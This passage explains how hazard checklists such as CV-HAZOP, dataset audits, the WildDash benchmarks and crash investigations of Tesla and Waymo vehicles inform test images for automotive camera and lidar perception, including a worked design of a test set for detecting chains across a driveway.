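The checklist is deliberately generic, so testers have to adapt it. They state what their algorithm should do and under which conditions, then check whether each entry's meaning, consequence and hazard apply. Six experts who did this for stereo vision, which measures distance with two cameras, kept 289 of the 947 entries. If an entry is too vague, the testers rewrite it for their task. They then look for the hazard in their existing images, and if it isn't there, they use the entry as an informal specification for a new image.

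For a pedestrian detector in city traffic, "more light sources" could become the specific hazard "pale clothing merges with a pale background under floodlights". If the collection contains no such picture, the testers can photograph someone in a white coat in front of a white wall at a brightly lit filling station. They have to check that the coat pixels reach 255, because automatic exposure will shorten the exposure and may remove the hazard. They also need a darker photograph from the same position, or the annotators will not be able to draw the reference box.

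The entry doesn't specify how many lamps are "more than expected", how far away the pedestrian should be or how much of the coat should be overexposed. One tester could produce an easy image from this row and another a nearly impossible one, and both could mark the row as covered. A graded series, like the three fog densities above, is more informative because it shows where the detector begins to fail.

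In their *ERCIM News* article, Zendel and colleagues treat a hazard such as glare as an equivalence class, a group of images that one image can represent. They hope to replace a million test kilometres with the right hundred. This is too optimistic, because partition testing needs each class to be homogeneous, and images with glare hardly are. The checklist can ensure that the test set includes glare, but one image of it isn't enough.

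### Extending the analysis to lidar

Car makers often add lidar to cameras so that one sensor can compensate for the other's failures. The benefit depends on whether the sensors fail at different times. If each sensor misses an obstacle in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, both miss it in one frame in 10,000. If half of the lidar's misses occur in frames where the camera also misses the obstacle, both miss it in one frame in 200.

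In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023), Zendel, Huemer and colleagues looked for causes of error that affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance by emitting laser pulses and timing their reflections. The team split the old "light sources" location in two to give the laser emitter its own, and added two parameters for combining single measurements into one three-dimensional point cloud. Five experts then produced 136 lidar entries, each linked to an entry in an existing hazard list for stereo cameras.

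| Condition | Stereo cameras | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light source | The lit object is overexposed | The sensor saturates and loses the signal |
| Very dark surface | The object shows no texture or shading | Too little light returns, so the object is invisible |
| Shiny surface | Mirror-like reflections appear | Mirroring distorts the response |
| Very transparent object | The object is invisible | The sensor measures what lies behind it |

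The experts started from the camera list, so their lidar hazards naturally have camera counterparts. The 136 entries therefore don't show what share of all lidar hazards also affects cameras. At least one linked entry has no camera counterpart in practice. Retroreflectors, such as those on road signs, can surround an object with false copies in the lidar data, but the table marks the effect on stereo vision as not applicable.

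The team also looked for shared failures in A2D2, a set of driving recordings published by Audi. Image classifiers searched about 41,000 frames for three camera hazards and flagged 3,455. People then inspected the lidar data for each of these frames.

| Camera hazard | Flagged frames | False alarms | Lidar unaffected | Slightly degraded | Strongly degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 1 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
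| Particles | 639 | 16 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Underexposure | 125 | 31 | 42 | 38 | 14 |

After false alarms were excluded, the lidar data were degraded in 68% of the frames with particles, but in only 8% of the overexposed ones. The overexposed area was often bright sky, where a lidar has nothing to measure. Many of the particles were spray from cars on wet motorways, which left gaps in the point clouds where the road and other vehicles should have been. So a camera and a lidar back each other up much better against a bright sky than against spray. These percentages are not general failure rates for lidar, because the team inspected only frames with a suspected camera hazard and did not compare them with ordinary frames. Audi had also cleaned the point clouds before publishing them.

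In the laboratory, the team placed difficult objects about 2.5 metres from a low-cost automotive lidar. With a glass pitcher, most of the measured points were wrong and lay on average 1.7 metres behind it, because the laser had reached the wall. An empty acrylic stand returned only 5% of the points that a plain reference surface did, but with a sheet of paper inside, the lidar measured it almost perfectly. Checklist entries are hypotheses, and the one about additional light held for only one of two lamp arrangements. Infrared lamps that delivered more than four times the power of the lidar's own emitter at its wavelength had no noticeable effect when they lit the object, but gaps appeared around the lamps when they faced the lidar directly.

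### What the grid guarantees

The 2015 paper calls its checklist a way to "ensure completeness of test datasets". The method does guarantee that somebody considered all 884 combinations. Without the grid, probably nobody would ask what happens when a light source is "reversed", but the question leads to a real effect, because a lamp is also an object and can cast a shadow. Zendel and colleagues report that even guide words that fitted a location badly led the analysts to interpretations they would have been unlikely to find otherwise.

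However, the experts create the grid. If they had left out the width and direction of a light beam as a parameter, they would never have considered 17 of the combinations, and nothing in the table would have revealed the gap. The meanings given to the combinations also depend on the analysts. For a "reversed" exposure, they imagined camera electronics that emit light instead of receiving it, but another team might have thought of something more useful or of nothing.

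"More than expected" also requires an expected value. In a chemical plant, the design documents provide one, but a generic vision system has no such value. The ODD can set some limits, such as the heaviest rain in which the car may drive, but it is unlikely to specify an expected number of lamps.

Most rows vary a single parameter. The guide word "as well as" adds some combinations, but the grid doesn't require testers to consider a low sun together with a wet road and a dirty windscreen, so they need a separate method for combining effects. The rows also aren't ranked by frequency or danger, so fog and the Doppler shift of a moving lamp each get one row.

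A second team could help estimate how many hazards the checklist is missing. Suppose one team finds 900 hazards, another independently finds 800, and 600 appear on both lists, so the second team has found two thirds of the first team's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 1,200 in total. The two lists together contain 1,100, which leaves about 100 undiscovered. The true number of undiscovered hazards would probably be higher, because obvious hazards are more likely to appear on both lists. Zendel and colleagues had several people work on the same combinations but did not publish such an estimate. They don't consider the checklist final and plan to add lessons from later tests and from systems in use.

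### Do the hazards carry over to neural networks?

When the checklist appeared, many vision algorithms still used hand-written rules, and CV-HAZOP tested its hazards on six stereo algorithms of this kind. Much of the list does not depend on the algorithm, since a neural network can't recover the outline of an overexposed coat either. But it may still detect the person from the visible head and legs, so the same hazard can affect its output differently.

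Other entries depend on how a particular algorithm works. Classical stereo software compares small patches from two cameras to find the same point in both. A plain white van is a hazard because all its patches look alike, and a row of identical fence posts is a hazard because the software may match the wrong ones. A network that looks for vans in a single image can use the outline and may have no trouble with either, but only testing can confirm that.

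The checklist covers learning, mostly under "algorithm". Its entries include wrong labels in the training data, training that stopped too early, and a model that has not learned enough variants of its task. These can cause failures, but they are hard to turn into test images because a photograph cannot show, for example, a wrong label. An entry under the camera's electronics is easier to use. It covers possible differences in noise between the training and test images, so a tester can add a noise level that the training data lacked.

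Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP's existing guide words unproven for machine learning. They redefine some of the words and apply HAZOP separately to the whole system, the network's development and the network's internal workings. For the development process, "less" means too little data, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. They tried this on an underwater vehicle that uses a neural network to find its dock, and traced low prediction accuracy to causes such as labelling mistakes. Their analysis is better suited to improving the development process than to choosing images.

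A more basic difficulty is that HAZOP assumes problems begin with a deviation, so its guide words don't lead directly to images that cause failures under normal conditions. For example, a network can miss a pedestrian in good light, at a normal distance and with a clean lens, perhaps because few people in its training data stood in front of a hedge.

In *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained*, Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024) get closer to it by starting from recognition instead of the path of the light. They took seven deficits from the psychology of human perception, such as the inability to separate a figure from its background, and searched publications on neural networks for similar failures.

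| Deficit | Example for a network |
|---|---|
| Incomplete domain knowledge | It does not recognise people in a forest |
| Foreground and background | It finds people in front of buildings but not in front of parks |
| Foreground and foreground | It cannot pick out one person in a crowd |
| Incomplete shape representation | It misses people shorter than 1.70 metres |
| Incomplete rotary representation | It recognises people from the front but not from the side |
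| Missing attribute integration | It sees an arm sticking out but does not infer a person |
| Faulty pattern association | It takes the print on a T-shirt for a traffic sign |

The examples illustrate the deficits and are not test results. Padusinski and colleagues acknowledge that people and networks can show similar deficits for different reasons, so the psychology can help testers decide where to look but doesn't explain why a network fails. The list has only seven items, far too few to specify images as CV-HAZOP's 947 can, and it omits glare and fog. But it suggests a kind of test that is hard to derive from CV-HAZOP. A tester can keep the pedestrian, the light and the camera the same and replace only the building in the background with a park. Neither background is a deviation, but if the detector finds the person in only one of the pictures, the background is the likely cause.

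## Whether listed hazards lower scores in stereo datasets and WildDash

A stereo camera takes two pictures of a scene from slightly different positions, and software looks for the same point in both. The point's horizontal shift between the two pictures, called the disparity, gives its distance, because near points shift more than far ones.

If the cameras sit half a metre apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels, the distance in metres is 350 (0.5 × 700) divided by the disparity in pixels. A wall with a disparity of 10 pixels is therefore 35 metres away. If the software calculates a disparity of 8 pixels instead, it puts the wall at 44 metres. The error can be much larger if the software matches a fence post in one image to the wrong one of several identical posts in the other.

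Zendel and colleagues used stereo vision to check whether the hazards in CV-HAZOP, their expert checklist, make images harder. They started with existing datasets for comparing stereo algorithms.

### Hazards in existing stereo datasets

Six experts had kept 289 entries for stereo vision. They could not judge another 106 from the images alone. They divided the 289 among themselves and looked for these hazards in two editions of the Middlebury dataset, which shows indoor still lifes, and in the KITTI dataset, which shows streets from a moving car. For each hazard they found, they outlined the affected area in at least one image.

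| Dataset | Image pairs | Images with a marked hazard | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI has more than eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards. Most of the hazards in all three datasets involved overexposure, underexposure, weak texture or one object hiding another. Many effects involving the air, the sensor or several interacting light sources were missing. The experts could stop after finding one example of a hazard, so the counts don't show how common each hazard is.

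Two analysts could read the same generic entry quite differently, so Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, rewrote the list as 117 precise descriptions of what a stereo image has to show. They surveyed 28 stereo datasets and searched the public ones that had ground truth and at least ten test images. At least two people examined each dataset. The affected area had to be large enough to matter, for example 1/64 of the image, and had to contain reference distances.

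Under these rules, the analysts found 14 hazards each in the Middlebury and KITTI datasets, and 16 each in HCI Training (difficult road scenes), Sintel (an animated film) and Freiburg (rendered scenes). Together the datasets covered 48 of the 117 entries, or 41%. Fifty entries appeared in none of them, and the other 19 were presumably those the analysts set aside because of missing ground truth, small areas or disagreement.

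KITTI's coverage was 26% in the first audit and 12% in the second, even though the second also included a newer edition of KITTI. Coverage fell because the second audit used a different list of hazards and stricter analysts, so a coverage figure means little without the list and rules used to produce it.

The 2017 paper also describes 32 missing cases that future datasets could include. In one, a row of lamps lies along the line the software searches, so any lamp can match any other. In others, two lenses are equally dirty but in different places, one camera is out of focus, or a crack runs across a lens. People who record a dataset presumably clean the lenses and discard faulty recordings, which would explain some of these gaps. Zendel's dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (2023), concludes that existing stereo datasets focus on standard situations and contain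 few visual hazards.

### Errors inside the marked areas

The outlines from the first audit allowed a direct check. Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the three datasets and counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 2 pixels or the algorithm gave no value. They compared the error rate in four areas:

- the hand-drawn outline of the hazard
- a box of the same size at the same place
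- a box of the same size at a random place
- the whole image, apart from a strip at the left border

The random box is the important control because small patches might have unusual error rates for reasons unrelated to hazards, and a random patch would then show the same effect.

In all 18 comparisons (six algorithms on three datasets), the error rate was higher inside the hazard outlines than over the whole image, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23 and by 1.6 on average. At the average factor, an algorithm that gets 10% of all pixels wrong would get 16% wrong inside the outlines. Random boxes had about the same error rates as whole images, while boxes around the hazards had error rates close to those inside the outlines, so the increase depended on the position of the area and not its size.

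KITTI is the weakest part of this evidence. Its ground truth comes from lidar, and the surfaces that disturb lidar are often the hazards themselves. Only 37% of the pixels inside the outlines had a reference distance, compared with more than 90% in both Middlebury editions, so the pixels that algorithms were most likely to get wrong may have gone unscored. The KITTI ratios also range from 1.05 to 2.23 across algorithms.

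Zendel describes the overall drop as statistically significant. But for SCAA, the algorithm with the value of 1.05, the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level, even when all three datasets were combined.

The experiment shows that experts with a checklist can point to difficult areas, but they might not have needed the checklist. Anyone who knows stereo vision might circle a mirror or a blank wall. A second group of experts working without the list would have settled this. The experts also drew too few outlines to rank the hazards, with only 101 for 76 hazards in KITTI.

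In 2017, Zendel and colleagues compared whole frames, using a newer selection of algorithms. They sorted the frames into five levels of difficulty, from less than 5% of pixels wrong to more than half. Frames with listed hazards clustered at the difficult end for every dataset and algorithm. But there were only 13 to 16 such frames per dataset, and the analysts had not picked them at random. If several frames showed the same hazard, they preferred one without other hazards, and otherwise took the one with the strongest effect and the largest affected area. Like hand-picking pictures of glare, this selection makes hazards look worse than they are on average.

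The team also found that 13 hazard frames from Sintel separated good algorithms from bad ones about as clearly as 13 random frames did. They call the hazard frames "a representative subset of the entire dataset", which may be true for ranking algorithms but can't be true for error rates, since these are much higher on the hazard frames.

### WildDash, a dataset built around hazards

Both audits depended on the hazards already in existing datasets. For *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues instead collected driving images because of their hazards. They searched YouTube for dashcam videos from many countries, looking for forward views with at least one hazard, and used only videos whose licence or owner allowed it. From about 1,800 candidate frames, they chose 70 for a public set and 141 for a hidden benchmark, to which they added 15 special images described below.

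The task was semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road", "person" or "sky" to every pixel. The score is again intersection over union, this time counted in pixels for each class and averaged over the classes.

The team couldn't find enough images to test each hazard separately, and a single image often doesn't show what caused an effect. Blur, for example, may come from motion or poor focus. They therefore merged the hazards into ten groups and rated the severity of each group in every frame as "none", "low" or "high". "High" meant that the hazard clearly affected large parts of the image or changed the appearance of people or vehicles.

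To measure the effect of a hazard, they calculated a network's score separately for the three severities. The published drops follow from

drop = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low)

For overexposure, the best of three baseline networks scored 32.2 on frames without the hazard, 23.5 at low severity and 17.0 at high severity. The high-severity score is 47% lower than the score without the hazard.

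This formula is biased towards showing a drop, because it compares the lower of two scores with the higher of two. If a hazard has no effect, but chance produces scores of 30 for "none", 31 for "low" and 29 for "high", the formula gives 1 − 29 / 31, or a 6% drop. Such small drops are therefore not evidence of an effect.

### The successor and its larger sample

A benchmark with 141 ordinary images has few for each hazard at each severity. In *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022) enlarged the collection to 5,032 frames of dashcam video from more than 150 countries. The WildDash website offers 4,256 of them publicly. The other 776 make up the benchmark, and the team keeps their correct labels secret.

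WildDash 2 also changed the task to panoptic segmentation, in which the network has to separate individual people and vehicles as well as classify pixels. Its score, panoptic quality, combines how well the matched regions overlap with how many regions match:

PQ = (average IoU of the matches) × TP / (TP + FP/2 + FN/2)

The earlier pedestrian example had 8 true positives (TP), 1 false positive (FP) and 2 false negatives (FN), so with an average IoU of 0.8 its panoptic quality would be 0.8 × 8 / (8 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.67.

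The team tested two networks, the first trained on Mapillary Vistas, a large collection of street images taken mostly in clear daylight. The second was the same network after further training on 3,618 frames from WildDash 2 and the same number from Mapillary. The team also applied a statistical test that ranks individual frames by score and calculates how likely the observed difference would be if the hazard had no effect. Brackets in the table mark drops that were not significant at the 5% level. The 2018 paper does not include such a test.

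| Hazard | 2018: score at "none" | 2018: score at "high" | 2018: drop | WildDash 2: first network | WildDash 2: second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 31.0 | 32.8 | 8% | 23% | (16%) |
| Covered or altered road surface | 29.0 | 26.6 | 17% | 47% | 21% |
| Lens distortion | 31.4 | 26.8 | 15% | (0%) | (0%) |
| Car's own bonnet visible | 32.9 | 22.4 | 32% | (9%) | 6% |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 30.4 | 5% | 3% | (3%) |
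| Overexposure | 32.2 | 17.0 | 47% | 16% | (7%) |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 20.8 | 34% | 28% | 11% |
| Particles (fog, rain, snow) | 30.2 | 29.3 | 3% | 30% | (15%) |
| Windscreen dirt and reflections | 31.8 | 27.8 | 12% | 29% | 26% |
| Unusual people or vehicles | 29.0 | 27.9 | 9% | (12%) | (6%) |

Occlusion is the only hazard with a small drop in every column. In 2018, frames with severe occlusion scored higher than frames without it, and the same was true of severe blur. The text of the 2018 paper lists blur among the high-impact hazards, but the paper's figures do not support this.

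The low figures for lens distortion and unusual objects in WildDash 2 are much weaker evidence. Only 0.1% of its frames show severe distortion, and 0.5% show severely unusual people or vehicles. If the hidden benchmark has the same mixture, it contains about three frames with severely unusual people or vehicles and perhaps none with severe distortion, which is too few for any test to detect a moderate effect.

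For several hazards, the score drops differ greatly between the two benchmarks. The drop for particles went from 3% to 30%, and the drop for a visible bonnet went from 32% to 9%. In 2018, Zendel and colleagues suspected that the particles group was too mixed, because it put light snowfall together with fog and heavy rain. The images, the network and the score all changed between the two studies, so nobody can tell which caused the differences. But a tester who had used the 2018 figures to remove fog from a test set and concentrate on bonnets would have chosen badly for the later network.

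Some of the significant results could be false alarms, since ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time when no hazard has any effect. With the threshold divided by ten to allow for this, five hazards remain significant for the first network: blur, altered road surfaces, particles, windscreen problems and underexposure.

The second network's drops are smaller for almost every hazard. The drop for altered road surfaces fell by more than half, from 47% to 21%, while the drop for windscreen problems hardly changed. A drop therefore depends on the network and its training data, so it can't serve as a fixed measure of how difficult a hazard is. All of these figures describe baseline networks from 2018 and 2022 and may be far off for a current network, which would have to be run on the benchmark to get its own figures.

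### Several hazards in one image

The shares of WildDash 2 frames that Zendel and colleagues publish for each hazard and severity add up to about 270%, so the average frame has about 2.7 hazard tags, one of them at high severity. A frame from a rainy night drive can have tags for underexposure, particles, blur and the windscreen, and a poor score on it then counts against all four. The score on frames tagged "blur" therefore also reflects everything else that tends to accompany blur.

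Scores also vary with location. In the 2018 benchmark, the best baseline network scored 31.3 in cities but 19.6 in tunnels. The team attributes the tunnel result to low light, uniform surfaces and the small number of tunnels in the training data. Dark frames can therefore score low for reasons other than underexposure.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a network scores 20 in every tunnel frame and 31 in every other frame, whether the frame is dark or bright. If 40% of the dark frames and 2% of the bright ones come from tunnels, the averages are

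dark: 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 31 = 26.6

bright: 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 31 = 30.8

The dark frames appear to score 14% lower, but darkness has no effect on this network, so adding night scenes to the training data would not help.

WildDash records the surroundings of each frame, but the 2018 benchmark is too small to compare dark and bright frames within cities only. Its 141 ordinary frames cover seven kinds of surroundings and three severities, an average of fewer than seven frames per combination. With a larger collection, testers could also estimate the effects of all tags together in one statistical model, but causes that nobody tagged could still affect the scores. To isolate a cause, testers have to change one factor and keep the rest of the scene the same, which is much easier with rendered images.

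The tags are rough, since a street at night and a shadow across half the picture can both count as severe underexposure. When Zendel and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the tags, it was right about blur in 53% of the validation frames, compared with 51% for always answering "none". The classifier worked with reduced images in which slight blur may disappear, so the tags are not necessarily the cause of the poor result, but a person who looks at frames at different sizes could be just as inconsistent.

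A network can lose points for misclassifying an object it has detected. The first network's panoptic quality on WildDash 2 was 37.6%, but it rose to 57.7% when regions only had to be assigned to the right broad group, such as "vehicle". Much of the lost score therefore came from confusing related classes, such as pickups and cars. For a planner, that is usually a far smaller problem than missing the vehicle.

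### Images that call for no answer

Every image so far had a correct answer that the network was supposed to give. Zendel and colleagues adopt a distinction from software testing between positive, border and negative tests. A positive test is a normal case. A border test is difficult, but the system should still produce something useful. In a negative test, the system is not expected to produce anything useful, and it passes if it marks its output as invalid. *Supplemental Material* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) describes one such case, a stereo image so dark that it consists mostly of sensor noise.

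The 15 special images in the first WildDash benchmark are negative tests. Five are altered street scenes, for example upside down or with inverted colours. Five show noise or almost nothing, such as a close-up of a white wall. The last five show out-of-place subjects, including an aquarium and an anthill. WildDash 2 has 144 negative tests, including drone pictures and an indoor volleyball match.

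Ordinary scoring encourages a network to guess rather than leave a pixel blank. A network that labels a doubtful pixel "person" with 10% confidence may gain a point, but it gains nothing by leaving the pixel blank. Benchmarks such as Cityscapes also ignore regions that the annotators marked as unknown, so a network loses no points for inventing a car there. A blank region is more useful to a planner than an invented road, because the planner can respond to it by slowing down.

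For recognisable objects in a negative test, Zendel and colleagues accept either the legitimate class or "invalid". The road in an upside-down street scene is still a road, so it would be unfair to penalise a network for labelling it as one. In WildDash 2, annotators label what they can, and the scoring program counts every pixel that the network declares invalid as correct. A network that declared everything invalid would therefore get a perfect score on the negative tests but be useless on the road, so negative scores need to be read together with scores on ordinary images.

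In 2018, a network trained on Cityscapes scored 7.2 on the negative tests, while the best baseline scored 27.4. The best baseline's confidence was also much lower on altered and out-of-place images than on ordinary ones. Developers could suppress its output when its confidence drops, although 15 images are far too few for choosing a threshold.

Many of these images are not relevant in the sense used here, because a car's camera will not normally be inside an aquarium. Images with noise or a black frame clearly are relevant, because a loose cable can produce either on any drive, and dried mud on the lens is even more likely. When testing time is limited, these negative tests deserve priority over images such as the anthill.

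### When the annotators cannot see the object either

Negative tests are simple if the whole image is useless, but harder if only one region of a street scene has lost its information. For example, low sun may turn the part of the picture where a pedestrian is standing uniformly white. An annotator who sees only this frame will label the region as sky or leave it blank, but one who also sees the next frame, in which the car has entered the shade, will know about the pedestrian.

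If an image does not show a pedestrian who is present and the annotators leave the region unlabelled, the score ignores it. Missing laser measurements had the same effect in KITTI, where they removed many of the hardest pixels. These omissions make a hazard look milder than it is. If the annotators label the pedestrian using the next frame, the network loses points for missing something that its input did not contain. But the pedestrian is in danger even when the pixels do not show a person, and the car maker has to know how often this happens.

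It therefore makes sense to record both what was in each region and whether a person could recognise it in the image. Testers can then count a missed pedestrian in the white region as a failure of the whole camera system rather than of the network. Marking the region as invalid is the best the network can do there, but confidently reporting an empty road is an error that better training might prevent.

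Some datasets have begun to record this kind of uncertainty. Zendel and colleagues mention ACDC, which contains driving images in normal and adverse conditions and describes how uncertain their content is under particular viewing conditions. The WildDash team selected videos partly because they contained frames before and after each hazard. The team wanted these frames for later work on moving scenes, but they could also help annotators find out what a blinded camera missed.

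## Road failures as a source of test conditions

Expert lists such as CV-HAZOP contain hazards that somebody thought of in advance. Crashes on public roads show which conditions have caused problems in practice, so testers can add those conditions to the list or give them more weight. ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that activates a weakness and produces a wrong output. This condition is often hard to identify after a crash, because public records usually describe what the car did in more detail than what its software perceived.

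In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for safety defects and can order recalls.

### A white trailer in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving east on a highway near Williston, Florida, using Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, an oncoming truck turned left across the car's two lanes, and the car struck its semitrailer. The Tesla's driver died. Neither he nor the car had braked, although NHTSA found in its reconstruction that he should have been able to see the trailer for at least seven seconds.

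The well-known explanation is low contrast. In a statement quoted by Green Car Reports, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. NHTSA closed its investigation, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), without finding a defect. It noted that car makers had not designed the emergency braking systems of that period to work reliably in some types of collision, including those with crossing vehicles. Such a system might therefore have failed to brake even if the trailer had stood out clearly against the sky.

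A tester should treat a pale trailer against a pale sky and a side view of a trailer across the road as two separate conditions. If the detector finds a red trailer but misses a white one in the same place, low contrast is the likely cause.

Overdrive's *DOT report on fatal 2016 Tesla crash with tractor-trailer* mentions that Tesla later updated Autopilot. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which another Tesla drove under the side of a slow-moving semitrailer and the impact sheared off its roof. This is a good reason to test side views of trailers in all sky conditions.

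### Glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into a later Tesla system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives the car under a human driver's supervision and relies only on cameras. The document opening the investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a car with FSD engaged entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury.

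By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes. NHTSA's findings, published under the same title, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), point to perception much more directly than the Florida documents do. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

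Glare and fog were already on the expert lists, so these crashes mainly confirm that both matter on the road. They also change what a test should check. FSD allegedly fails to detect that its view is degraded and warn the driver appropriately. The expected output for an image of a car in front of a low sun should therefore include both a box around the car and a signal that glare has degraded the view. A system that misses the car but reports the glare early still gives the driver a chance to brake. Testing whether the warning comes early enough requires a sequence of images.

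NHTSA's questions to Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) are useful for planning such tests. The agency asks for the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with measures of severity such as fog density. It also asks how many instances in the training, validation and test data represent fog, glare or airborne dust. Its definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions the car can overcome by itself, such as ordinary rain with its wipers or darkness with its headlights.

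Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also says that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates degradation caused by glare, and NHTSA has asked for the test results.

The investigation is now an engineering analysis, which NHTSA estimates covers 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) explains that this is the agency's last investigative step. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and in October Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as under way.

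### Chains and gates

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), after 22 incidents with Waymo's driverless taxis. Seventeen were crashes, some of them with gates, chains or parked vehicles. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), the agency wrote that several of the cars had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Unlike glare and fog, which trouble people too, these objects would have seemed easy to a human tester, who might never have thought to include them in a test.

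A year later, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA had cited seven of them, and Waymo supplied the other nine. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the object or how it responded, without specifying which, and left the field for the cause blank.

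Waymo was already working on the problem when the investigation began. It released improved software on 7 November 2024 and had installed it on every car by 26 December, months before the formal recall. Waymo states that this version made such collisions significantly less likely. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo does not state which version that car was running. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing this recall and an earlier one over a collision with a utility pole, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

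Waymo's explanation leaves open whether test images could have exposed the error. Images of chains could have done so if the detector missed the chain. If the detector found it and the planner drove on regardless, the perception function would have passed those tests. A later Waymo recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), clearly describes the second kind of failure. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on, so more images of flooded roads would not have helped. While it develops a final remedy, Waymo has restricted its cars at times and places with a high risk of flooding, which narrows the ODD and therefore the set of relevant images.

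A crash from July 2025, after the software update, is harder to classify. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11467*, a copy of Waymo's report to NHTSA, a car stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking lot in Los Angeles and then drove into it at low speed. The car had evidently detected the arm at first, so either it lost the detection while waiting or the planner moved it forward despite the detection.

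### From one chain to a test set

A tester at another company might read Waymo's recall report and want to know whether her own camera-based detector would find a chain. The report doesn't give the thickness, distance or lighting of any chain, so she has to choose these herself.

She first lists the reasons a chain could be difficult: it covers very few pixels, the road remains visible above and below it, and the training data may contain no class for it. She can calculate the first of these. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a chain 2 centimetres thick at a distance of d metres is 700 × 0.02 / d, or 14/d, pixels high in the image. If the chain covers only part of a pixel, the camera mixes its brightness with that of the road. The last column assumes a chain brightness of 40, a road brightness of 120, and a chain that lines up with the rows of pixels.

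| Distance | Height of the chain in pixels | Darkest pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 2 | 40 |
| 14 m | 1 | 40 |
| 21 m | 0.67 | 67 |
| 28 m | 0.5 | 80 |
| 56 m | 0.25 | 100 |

A car travelling at 40 km/h that reacts within half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 5.6 + 15.4 = 21 metres to stop. The detector therefore has to find this chain from at least 21 metres away, where it is still thinner than a pixel in the image.

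The chain's distance, thickness and contrast with the road are obvious parameters. She adds its sag, its angle to the camera, and whether a sign hangs from it. Three values for each of these six parameters would give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. If she starts from a medium case and changes one parameter at a time, she needs only 13 images. But she will not find out what happens when the chain is both far away and nearly the colour of the road.

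| Group | Example | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| The incident | Grey chain across a driveway at 21 m | Barrier |
| Easier and harder versions | The same chain at 7, 14 and 28 m | Barrier up to 21 m, either answer beyond |
| Near variants | Rope, steel cable, barrier arm, closed gate | Barrier |
| The scene without the effect | The same driveway with no chain | Free path |
| Lookalikes | Shadow of a cable, seam of tar, chain lying flat on the ground | Free path |

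The near variants help her find the cause. A closed gate is far larger than a chain, so if the detector misses both, thinness cannot be the whole explanation. The empty driveway and the lookalikes are just as important, because a detector that reports a barrier at every driveway would pass all the other groups but brake unnecessarily on the road. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA likewise asks how the company reduced false braking in poor visibility and whether this led to more missed detections.

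The test designer also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. The usual 50% minimum for intersection over union (IoU) does not work here. If the reference box around a taut chain is 2 pixels high and the detector's box is 1 pixel too low, the boxes share one row of pixels and together cover three, so the IoU is 0.33. That counts as a miss even though the detector has located the chain almost perfectly. A more sensible criterion is that the detector must report a barrier across the path and place it within, say, 10% of the right distance.

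She sets aside the images of ropes and cables before the developers see them. The developers can use the chain images to reproduce the failure and retrain the network. If the retrained network finds chains but still misses ropes, it has learned to recognise chains rather than thin barriers in general. If the detector passes every group from the start, she should look at the planner next.

### What crash records leave out

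All of these investigations rest on a small number of crashes. Tesla, for example, estimated that its update might have affected three of nine. Those nine were not a random sample of all such crashes, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere between about 7% and 70%.

The counts also cannot be converted to crash rates without the mileage driven in each condition. Suppose 9 of a system's 100 crashes happened in poor visibility. Its crash rate there would be almost five times as high as elsewhere if it did 2% of its driving in such conditions, but slightly lower than elsewhere if it did 10%. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility.

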